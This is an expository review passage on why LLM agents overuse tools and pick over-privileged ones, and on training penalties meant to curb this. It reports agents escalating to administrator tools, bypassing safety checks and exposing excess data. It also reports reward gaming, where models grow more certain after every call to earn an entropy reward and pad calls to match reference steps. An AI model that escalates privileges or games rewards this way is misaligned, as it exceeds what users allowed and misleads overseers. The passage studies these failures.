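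One study used 544 simulated scenarios, each with six tools, any of which could complete the task. Three had ordinary permissions and three had more than the task needed. The ordinary tools sometimes failed with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and the agent had five turns. A scenario counted as over-privileged if the agent used a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

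Only some of this is needless reading. Of the five kinds of scenario, the closest to it is exposing more data than necessary, with rates of 54.5% for Qwen3-8B, 10.1% for GPT-5.2 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen3-8B bypassed safety checks (87.1%) and took on administrator authority (83.5%) much more often.

Errors prompted most of the escalation. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. An agent that habitually prefers powerful tools would tend to pick them from the start. Escalating after a failure looks more like a judgement that the ordinary tools don't work, which is reasonable after a permanent fault but premature after a lost connection.

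#### Showing agents how powerful their tools are

An agent may also fail to notice which tools are powerful. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the same 544 scenarios. The first call to each ordinary tool failed and the second succeeded, so an agent never needed a powerful tool. In one condition, every tool description ended with a label such as "administer, cost 8/10". In another, the prompt told the agent to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry at the same level after an error. A third condition combined the two.

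Each cell below gives the share of scenarios in which the agent escalated before trying every ordinary tool, then the share it completed without any powerful tool.

| Model | Nothing added | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6%, 6.4% | 40.6%, 5.0% | 29.8%, 11.0% | 16.2%, 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4%, 18.8% | 19.1%, 21.5% | 9.9%, 39.5% | 2.9%, 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6%, 3.9% | 5.7%, 5.7% | 5.0%, 18.8% | 0.9%, 30.7% |
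| GPT-5.2 | 5.7%, 50.9% | 2.4%, 52.4% | 1.5%, 68.9% | 0.0%, 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5%, 11.9% | 1.1%, 14.7% | 0.7%, 30.0% | 0.9%, 20.0% |

Labels alone cut early escalation by as much as 19.3 points, in Qwen3.5-397B, but mostly by delaying it. The agent tried all three ordinary tools, received an error from each, and then used the powerful one, so the share of scenarios in which it used a powerful tool at some point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. The instruction reduced escalation more because it told the agent to try the same tool again. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of the scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

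The content of the labels mattered. Labels in the same format that gave a typical response time instead did not reduce early escalation in any model, and in DeepSeek-v3.2 they raised it by 12.1 points. In a smaller test on two Qwen models, most of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced 30% of the cost figures with random ones. If the agents had a fixed preference for powerful tools, information about the tools' power would not change their choices this way. The agents seem to have some preference for less powerful tools that they apply only when the prompt makes the difference in power clear.

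Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated, but it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios with nothing added. In most of them it tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, and reported the failure without retrying. This is safer for the user than trying to use administrator rights, but a second attempt would have worked.

Neither study compares a model before and after it learned to use tools by reinforcement learning, so the cause of the escalation remains open. Yang, Bu and colleagues did show that further training models to prefer an ordinary tool when one is enough substantially reduced needless use of powerful tools while general ability held steady. It is therefore plausible that ordinary training never penalized agents for using more powerful tools than they needed.

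## Penalties and other corrections

The extra training by Yang, Bu and colleagues corrected only one kind of excess. A more general correction is to penalize every tool call during training, most simply by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each call.

### A flat price per call

Suppose again that all eight rollouts answer an easy question correctly and that four of them make two calls each. Without a penalty, every advantage is 0. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, the four rollouts with calls earn 0.9 and the other four earn 1.0. The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the rollouts with calls get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1.

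On the hard question, three of the four rollouts with two calls are correct, and so is one of the four without calls. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, the rollouts with calls receive rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0, and those without receive 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average normalized advantage of the rollouts with calls is then +0.46, compared with +0.5 without a penalty. (If wrong answers are penalized too, it is +0.42.) A small penalty therefore has an effect mainly where calls are useless.

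Lowering the penalty makes little difference on the easy question. At 0.005 per call the rewards are 0.99 and 1.0, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are still −1 and +1. Raising the penalty mostly affects the hard question, where tool calls stop being worthwhile once the penalty reaches about 0.33 per call.

The penalty works this well only if easy questions stay in the training set. If one of the eight rollouts fails, and the failure is as likely to fall among those with calls as among those without, the average push against calling shrinks from 1 to about 0.14. Many training recipes discard questions that every rollout answers correctly, which are the ones where a penalty is most effective.

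### Comparing each rollout with the shortest correct one

*Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Hongru Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OTC-PO, a training method based on the ideas in the position paper on knowledge boundaries, which has the same first author. OTC-PO multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that depends on the number of tool calls. A wrong answer earns nothing, however few calls it took, so the agent can't gain by giving up early.

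In the GRPO version, the factor compares each correct rollout with the shortest correct one for the same question. If the shortest made n calls and another made m, the second earns

reward = sin(π × m / (m + n))

This is 1 when m equals n. If the shortest correct rollout made one call, then two calls earn 0.87, three earn 0.71 and four earn 0.59. (A separate formula covers questions that some rollout answers correctly without a call.)

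On question-answering and mathematics benchmarks, OTC-PO cut calls by up to 68.3% and raised tool productivity by up to 215.4%, while accuracy stayed comparable. Hongru Wang and colleagues define tool productivity as the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls, so it can rise while accuracy falls. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) lists one such case for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. On AIME 2025, OTC-PO cut the model's calls from 2.3 to 1.1 per problem and raised its productivity by 80.2%, but its accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a loss of one problem in thirty.

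Other groups have also reduced tool calls with OTC-PO. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models and tested them on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that require searching, reading files and running code. Calls per task fell from 8.3 to 4.1 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 8.3 to 5.0 for the 9-billion-parameter model, while success rates hardly changed. *ToolSciVer* (2026) describes an agent that checks scientific claims against charts and text. Adding the OTC-PO factor to its reward cut calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim, even though the test prompt encouraged tool use, and raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points on two benchmarks.

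### Correcting models that already call too much

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a penalty can undo tool overuse after training has produced it. After outcome-only training of their Qwen2.5 models, they continued reinforcement learning with a penalty of 0.05 per call on correct answers. Each cell below shows accuracy and calls per problem before and after this second stage.

| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
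|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 92.3%, 2.2 calls → 92.4%, 0.3 calls | 40.0%, 4.5 calls → 35.8%, 2.3 calls | 23.3%, 8.6 calls → 24.2%, 2.5 calls |
| 32B | 94.1%, 0.5 calls → 94.9%, 0.1 calls | 56.9%, 3.2 calls → 59.2%, 1.5 calls | 54.7%, 4.1 calls → 53.3%, 1.7 calls |

Across the three benchmarks, the 7B model's calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Zeng and colleagues report that the 32B model's calls fell from 2.8 to 1.1 and its accuracy rose by 0.9 points, but the figures in the table give a starting average of 2.6 calls and a gain of 0.6 points.

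Calls fell by 80% or more on the easy problems and by 49% to 71% on the hard ones. This fits both the arithmetic and the free-calls explanation, which predicts that the least useful calls go first. But the drop was still large on the hard problems, where some calls were presumably useful. The largest loss of accuracy, 4.2 points for the 7B model on AIME 2024, is ten attempts out of 240, so it could be chance.

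The second stage also used groups of 32 rollouts instead of 16. In a separate comparison of group sizes, the 7B model averaged 4.7 to 5.1 calls whatever the size, which suggests that the price caused the fall. (The researchers don't state clearly which reward those runs used.)

#### Training on chosen examples

A developer can also correct overuse without penalizing tool calls, by training the model on better examples. For SMART, Qian and colleagues wrote worked solutions that alternate between steps the model should do from memory and steps that need a tool, with a reason for each choice. Models fine-tuned on these solutions made 24% fewer tool calls and performed 37% better.

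Zeng and colleagues instead built examples from each model's own behaviour. They ran 1,024 attempts on every GSM8K training question and paired attempts that made many calls with attempts that made at most one. They then used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the other. ReTool-32B's calls fell by 82.8%, or 2.56 per question, and its accuracy with the tool rose by 3 points. Qwen3-8B's calls fell by only 22.7%, and its accuracy rose by 1 point overall but fell from 43.3% to 33.3% on AIME 2024.

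They describe this as aligning what the model thinks it knows with what it actually knows, but the pairs don't establish that. The preferred attempt is simply the one with fewer calls, so the training could equally have weakened a habit of calling tools without changing the model's judgement.

#### What a quick reversal means for habit

Zeng and colleagues averaged their results over checkpoints taken after 20, 40 and 60 updates of preference training, so ReTool-32B lost most of its excess calls within a few dozen updates. The tendency was therefore not hard to remove.

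Unnecessary tool calling could still be a habit in the psychologists' sense, even though these corrections reduced it. Rats in a devaluation test get no feedback on their lever presses, whereas the models trained with these corrections got feedback on their calls at every update. A rat that got a shock from the lever would also stop pressing, whether or not pressing had been a habit.

Habits may also form as quickly as they disappear. Yang, Zhang and colleagues needed only 30 steps of GRPO to make an agent search when it saw a tag, and a judge-based penalty during training prevented this habit. Small changes to the weights seem to be enough to create or remove a habit, so how quickly training removes one is weak evidence about what kind of tendency it was.

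### Charging more on easy questions

A fixed penalty per call does not vary with the difficulty of the question, and some researchers worry that it suppresses useful calls. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) also pointed out that agents training with tools rarely produce a rollout without a call, so GRPO usually has no such rollout to compare with those that contain needless calls. Their method, EAPO, runs at least two of every sixteen rollouts without tools. The prompt for those rollouts forbids calls, and the software blocks any that the model attempts.

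EAPO then scales the penalty by difficulty. If d is the share of rollouts that got the question wrong, and x is the number of calls a rollout made beyond the fewest in any correct rollout, the reward is

reward = [d + (1 − d) × e^(−x)] × original reward

Suppose that 14 of 16 rollouts are correct, one of them without a call. Then d is 0.125, and a correct rollout with two calls keeps 24% of its reward. If 4 of 16 are correct, d is 0.75 and the same rollout keeps 78%. A lucky guess on a hard question therefore takes less reward away from the rollouts that looked the answer up.

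On nine benchmarks, three models trained with EAPO made 18% to 25% fewer calls than with plain GRPO, and their average performance was 7% to 10% higher. EAPO also changes how much each token counts in the update, so the penalty does not account for all of that gain. On HotpotQA, the 7B model scored about the same as under GRPO (F1 of 54.1 against 54.4), with 2.0 calls instead of 2.6.

The savings for the 7B model came entirely from searches. Its calls per mathematics problem went from 0.96 under GRPO to 0.99 under EAPO, and it still ran code about once for every GSM8K problem, although the original model solved 90.2% of them with no tool. Chen and colleagues introduce tool abuse with the example of a model that runs Python for trivial arithmetic, and calls of this kind remained. One possible reason is that the tool-free rollouts had a different prompt, so the model may have learned to answer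 directly only when the prompt forbids tools.

#### A correct answer with a negative score

Fang and Sun had more success on easy mathematics. They penalize calls only in correct rollouts, and only on questions that more than a fifth of the rollouts get right. They also object to what they call sign reversal under a flat penalty, which occurs in the worked example. The four rollouts with calls on the easy question get an advantage of −1 although their answers are right, so the update also discourages the sound reasoning around the calls.

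One remedy is to calculate separate advantages for accuracy and economy, and to cap the second at just under the size of the first plus a small constant. A correct rollout then normally keeps a positive score. In a test with a smaller model, training without the cap became unstable around step 1,100 and collapsed. The cap also nearly removes the penalty on questions that every rollout gets right, because the accuracy advantage there is 0. Most of the penalty's effect must therefore come from questions that a few rollouts get wrong.

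| Model and benchmark | Plain GRPO | With Fang and Sun's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, GSM8K | 86.5%, 1.19 calls | 87.1%, 0.22 calls |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.0%, 0.83 calls | 92.8%, 0.02 calls |
| 7B, AMC 2023 (a mathematics competition) | 74.7%, 1.44 calls | 72.3%, 1.02 calls |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 33.8%, 2.02 calls | 37.1%, 1.45 calls |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 27.1%, 2.01 calls | 27.3%, 1.57 calls |

The agent almost stopped running code on GSM8K and ran it about a quarter less often on AIME. When the researchers disabled the tool for both, the agent also beat plain GRPO by 4.8 points on AIME 2024. This gives some support to Hongru Wang's argument that a model in training gets no practice at the tasks it delegates.

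Searching was much harder to reduce. Fang and Sun trained a 3B model with Search-R1's recipe, and it averaged 1.00 or 1.01 searches on each of seven question sets, from simple trivia to MuSiQue, where every question needs several facts. This looks like a context-free habit, but the prompt might explain it, since they give no figures for the model before training. With their penalty, the average fell only to 0.95 and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 31.3%. MuSiQue, where searching is most necessary, was among the sets with the smallest falls. They attribute the modest reduction to stopping training early, at 200 steps, and to factual questions needing searches more often than arithmetic needs code.

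### Scoring accuracy and economy separately

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Act Wisely*, a study from Alibaba, that any single reward for both aims will fail, because a large penalty suppresses calls the agent needs and a small one gets lost in the much larger variation between right and wrong answers. In the hard question above, for example, the penalty moved the average push only from +0.5 to +0.46. In the easy question, however, GRPO magnifies even a tiny penalty to full strength. Yan and colleagues had removed questions that the model solved in all or none of eight attempts, so they trained mostly on questions where a small penalty has little effect.

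HDPO computes a weighted sum of two advantages. The first compares all the rollouts on accuracy. The second compares only the correct rollouts, scoring each 1/(T + 1) for T tool calls, and has 0.15 times the weight of the first. If fewer than two rollouts are correct, the second advantage is 0, so the incentive to make fewer calls has little effect while the model is still learning the task.

In the worked example, rollouts with calls on the easy question now get −0.15 and the others get +0.15, instead of −1 and +1. On the hard question, the average push towards calling is about +0.44. Compared with a flat penalty of 0.05, HDPO therefore discourages calls less on easy questions and encourages them slightly more on hard ones.

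The resulting agent, Metis, answers questions about images and can run code or search. Yan and colleagues report that it used a tool on 2% of questions, compared with 98% under standard GRPO. They don't say which benchmark this refers to, and the figure counts all calls, not just redundant ones. Accuracy was about 3 points higher than under standard GRPO on several benchmarks, for example 54.1% compared with 51.0% on questions that require reasoning about charts. Raising the weight from 0.15 to 0.20 removed most of the gain, and on one benchmark the agent did worse than with no penalty.

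Along with the reward, the prompt and the fine-tuning data discouraged unnecessary tool calls. The prompt told the agent not to call tools to confirm what it already knew, and the researchers had removed from the fine-tuning examples every question that the original model solved without a tool in all eight attempts.

A rate of 2% also leaves unclear whether the agent is choosing the right moments to use its tools or has nearly stopped using them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an agent nearly stopped zooming even without a penalty on tool calls. To tell which is happening, one would have to check whether Metis makes its remaining calls on questions it can't answer without tools. Yan and colleagues show this only in a few chosen cases.

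### Rewarding calls that reduce uncertainty

Counting calls doesn't distinguish useful calls from useless ones. In *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to tell them apart without a judge by using entropy, which is low when the model is nearly certain of its next token and high when many tokens are about equally likely. For each call, they compared the average entropy of the model's reasoning just before the call with that of its reasoning just after.

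In a first test, GPT-4o-mini rated each tool call as useful or not. Qwen3-8B's entropy fell on average after useful calls and rose after useless ones. The pattern mostly held for Llama-3.1-8B, though its entropy stayed about the same after useful searches on factual questions.

They built two rewards from this. The sparse reward multiplies the score for the answer by the share of the rollout's calls that lowered entropy, so a rollout in which three of four calls lowered it keeps 75% of its score. A rollout with no calls keeps its full score. The dense reward gives a bonus for each call that lowers entropy.

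| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy, calls | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy, calls |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 37.2%, 3.98 | 31.7%, 5.42 |
| Then GRPO | 38.9%, 1.97 | 36.4%, 2.02 |
| Then sparse entropy reward | 37.8%, 1.64 | 36.4%, 1.66 |
| Then dense entropy reward | 42.4%, 3.99 | 39.0%, 3.60 |

The sparse version makes 35% fewer calls than the average of the baselines for Qwen and 48% fewer for Llama. Li, Wang and colleagues report a cut of 72.07%, but in their table that figure is how many more calls the baselines make than the sparse version. The baselines also include models that had no reinforcement learning. Compared with plain GRPO, the cut is 17% or 18%. Plain GRPO, which has no penalty on calls and no entropy term, had already halved the number of calls made after supervised fine-tuning, which is another case of an outcome-based reward reducing calls.

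The dense version gives the best accuracy but makes about twice as many calls as GRPO, so it does not correct overuse. The extra calls are acceptable where calls use few resources, since a user may prefer a better answer to a shorter attempt.

Entropy also became a less reliable sign of a useful call once it was used as the reward. Before training, entropy on a set of long search tasks barely changed after useless calls. After training with the sparse reward, it fell sharply after useless calls too, by more than it had fallen after useful calls before training. The share of calls that GPT-4o-mini rated useful rose only from 14.0% to 16.4%. A model can apparently earn this reward by becoming more certain after every call, whatever the call returned.

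A reward for making the right calls can also encourage unnecessary ones. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes training in which the agent earned more for each step it matched in a reference solution. Without a penalty for extra calls, the easiest way to match more steps is to make more calls. The researchers added a penalty that applies only when the number of calls exceeds a budget based on the reference solution. Without this penalty, combined performance on three benchmarks fell by about 9 points.

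### When the calls disappear

Training can also cause the opposite problem, where a model learns not to call tools. When Ye and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with OTC-PO, its tool calls fell to 0.01 per rollout after step 300, so they had to use an earlier checkpoint for their comparisons.

OTC-PO's moving standard makes this easier. The standard is the shortest correct rollout, which gets shorter as rollouts do, and one lucky guess without a call lowers the reward of every rollout in which the model looked the answer up. Once no rollout contains a call, GRPO has none to reinforce, which is the same obstacle that Yu and colleagues met with their bonus.

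Before training starts, *CARE-PO* uses a judge model to reduce a successful example attempt at each question to its essential steps, and the number of steps becomes the question's budget. A correct answer earns a reward between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how many calls the rollout made relative to the budget. Repeated calls count twice, and missing evidence is added to the count, so a rollout that guesses correctly without a call earns the same reward as one that used its whole budget. The training program also adds the successful example to each group of rollouts. If the model's own rollouts gather nothing and fail, the example raises the group's average, and they all score below it.

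The 27B model's tool calls on GAIA fell from 10.7 to 5.2 per task, and its success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4%. The 9B model's calls fell from 8.3 to 3.4 with no clear change in success. More than half of the 9B model's reduction came from attempts that had previously run to the limit of 20 calls, nearly all of which had failed. This explains how an agent can make fewer calls without doing worse. Calls also fell by 57.5% on the 37 tasks that the model answered correctly in every run before and after training. A judge rated 21% of the removed calls as necessary.

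When the prompt gave the untrained 9B model a limit on calls, the model made slightly more of them (8.5 instead of 8.3) and its success rate fell from 40.2% to 35.4%. Software can enforce a limit, but Chen and colleagues point out that a small cap cuts off attempts at complex problems that need more steps, and the agent then gets no reward for work that was on the right track.

Ye and colleagues also trained one model with two penalties for tool calls. A tag in the prompt marked each training rollout as low or high effort, and the penalty per call was larger in the low-effort ones. After training, the 9B model made 3.4 calls per task with the low tag and 4.4 with the high one. Part of the difference comes from the meaning of the words, because a copy trained with the same penalty for both tags still made 4.1 and 4.9 calls. This is a deliberate version of Yang, Zhang and colleagues' planted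 tags, except that here the tag indicates the actual penalty for a call.

### Other tasks, other tools and the end of the price

A correction is more useful if it also reduces unnecessary tool calls in situations that the training did not include. The preference training by Zeng and colleagues partly tests this, since all of its examples came from grade-school problems. On AIME competition problems, ReTool-32B's calls fell from 3.1 to 1.2 for 2024 and from 3.1 to 2.5 for 2025, and its accuracy rose on both sets. Qwen3-8B changed less consistently, and its calls rose from 1.2 to 1.5 on AIME 2025.

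Ye and colleagues tested their models on four sets of questions that need facts from several sources. On HotpotQA, the 4B model's accuracy depended on the method of correction. The original model answered 45.2% of questions correctly with an average of 2.9 tool calls. After OTC-PO it answered 30.6% correctly with 0.8 calls, and after *CARE-PO*, with the low-effort tag, 44.8% with 1.3. The larger models didn't always do as well. On another of the sets, the 9B model's success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% with the same tag.

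These questions were not in the training data, but three of the four sets, including HotpotQA, had contributed other questions to it. The fourth set had not, which makes it a better test. On that set, Bamboogle, the 4B model kept its success rate (48.8% against 47.2%) while its calls fell from 2.2 per question to about 0.9.

All of these tests used the tools that the models had trained with. Teaching a model restraint with one tool and then testing it with a different one would help to show what it had learned. A model that had learned to judge its own knowledge better should be more selective with any tool, whereas one that had only learned to write fewer Python calls should search as often as before.

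None of these studies removed the penalty and then continued training. Under GRPO, questions that every rollout answers correctly would then give no training signal, so the model should keep making few calls on them unless something it learns on harder questions changes that. On questions where calls help, the number of calls should rise again. If calls increased on both kinds of question, the most likely reason would be that the model still treats calling as one general tendency, which the penalty had reduced without making it more selective.
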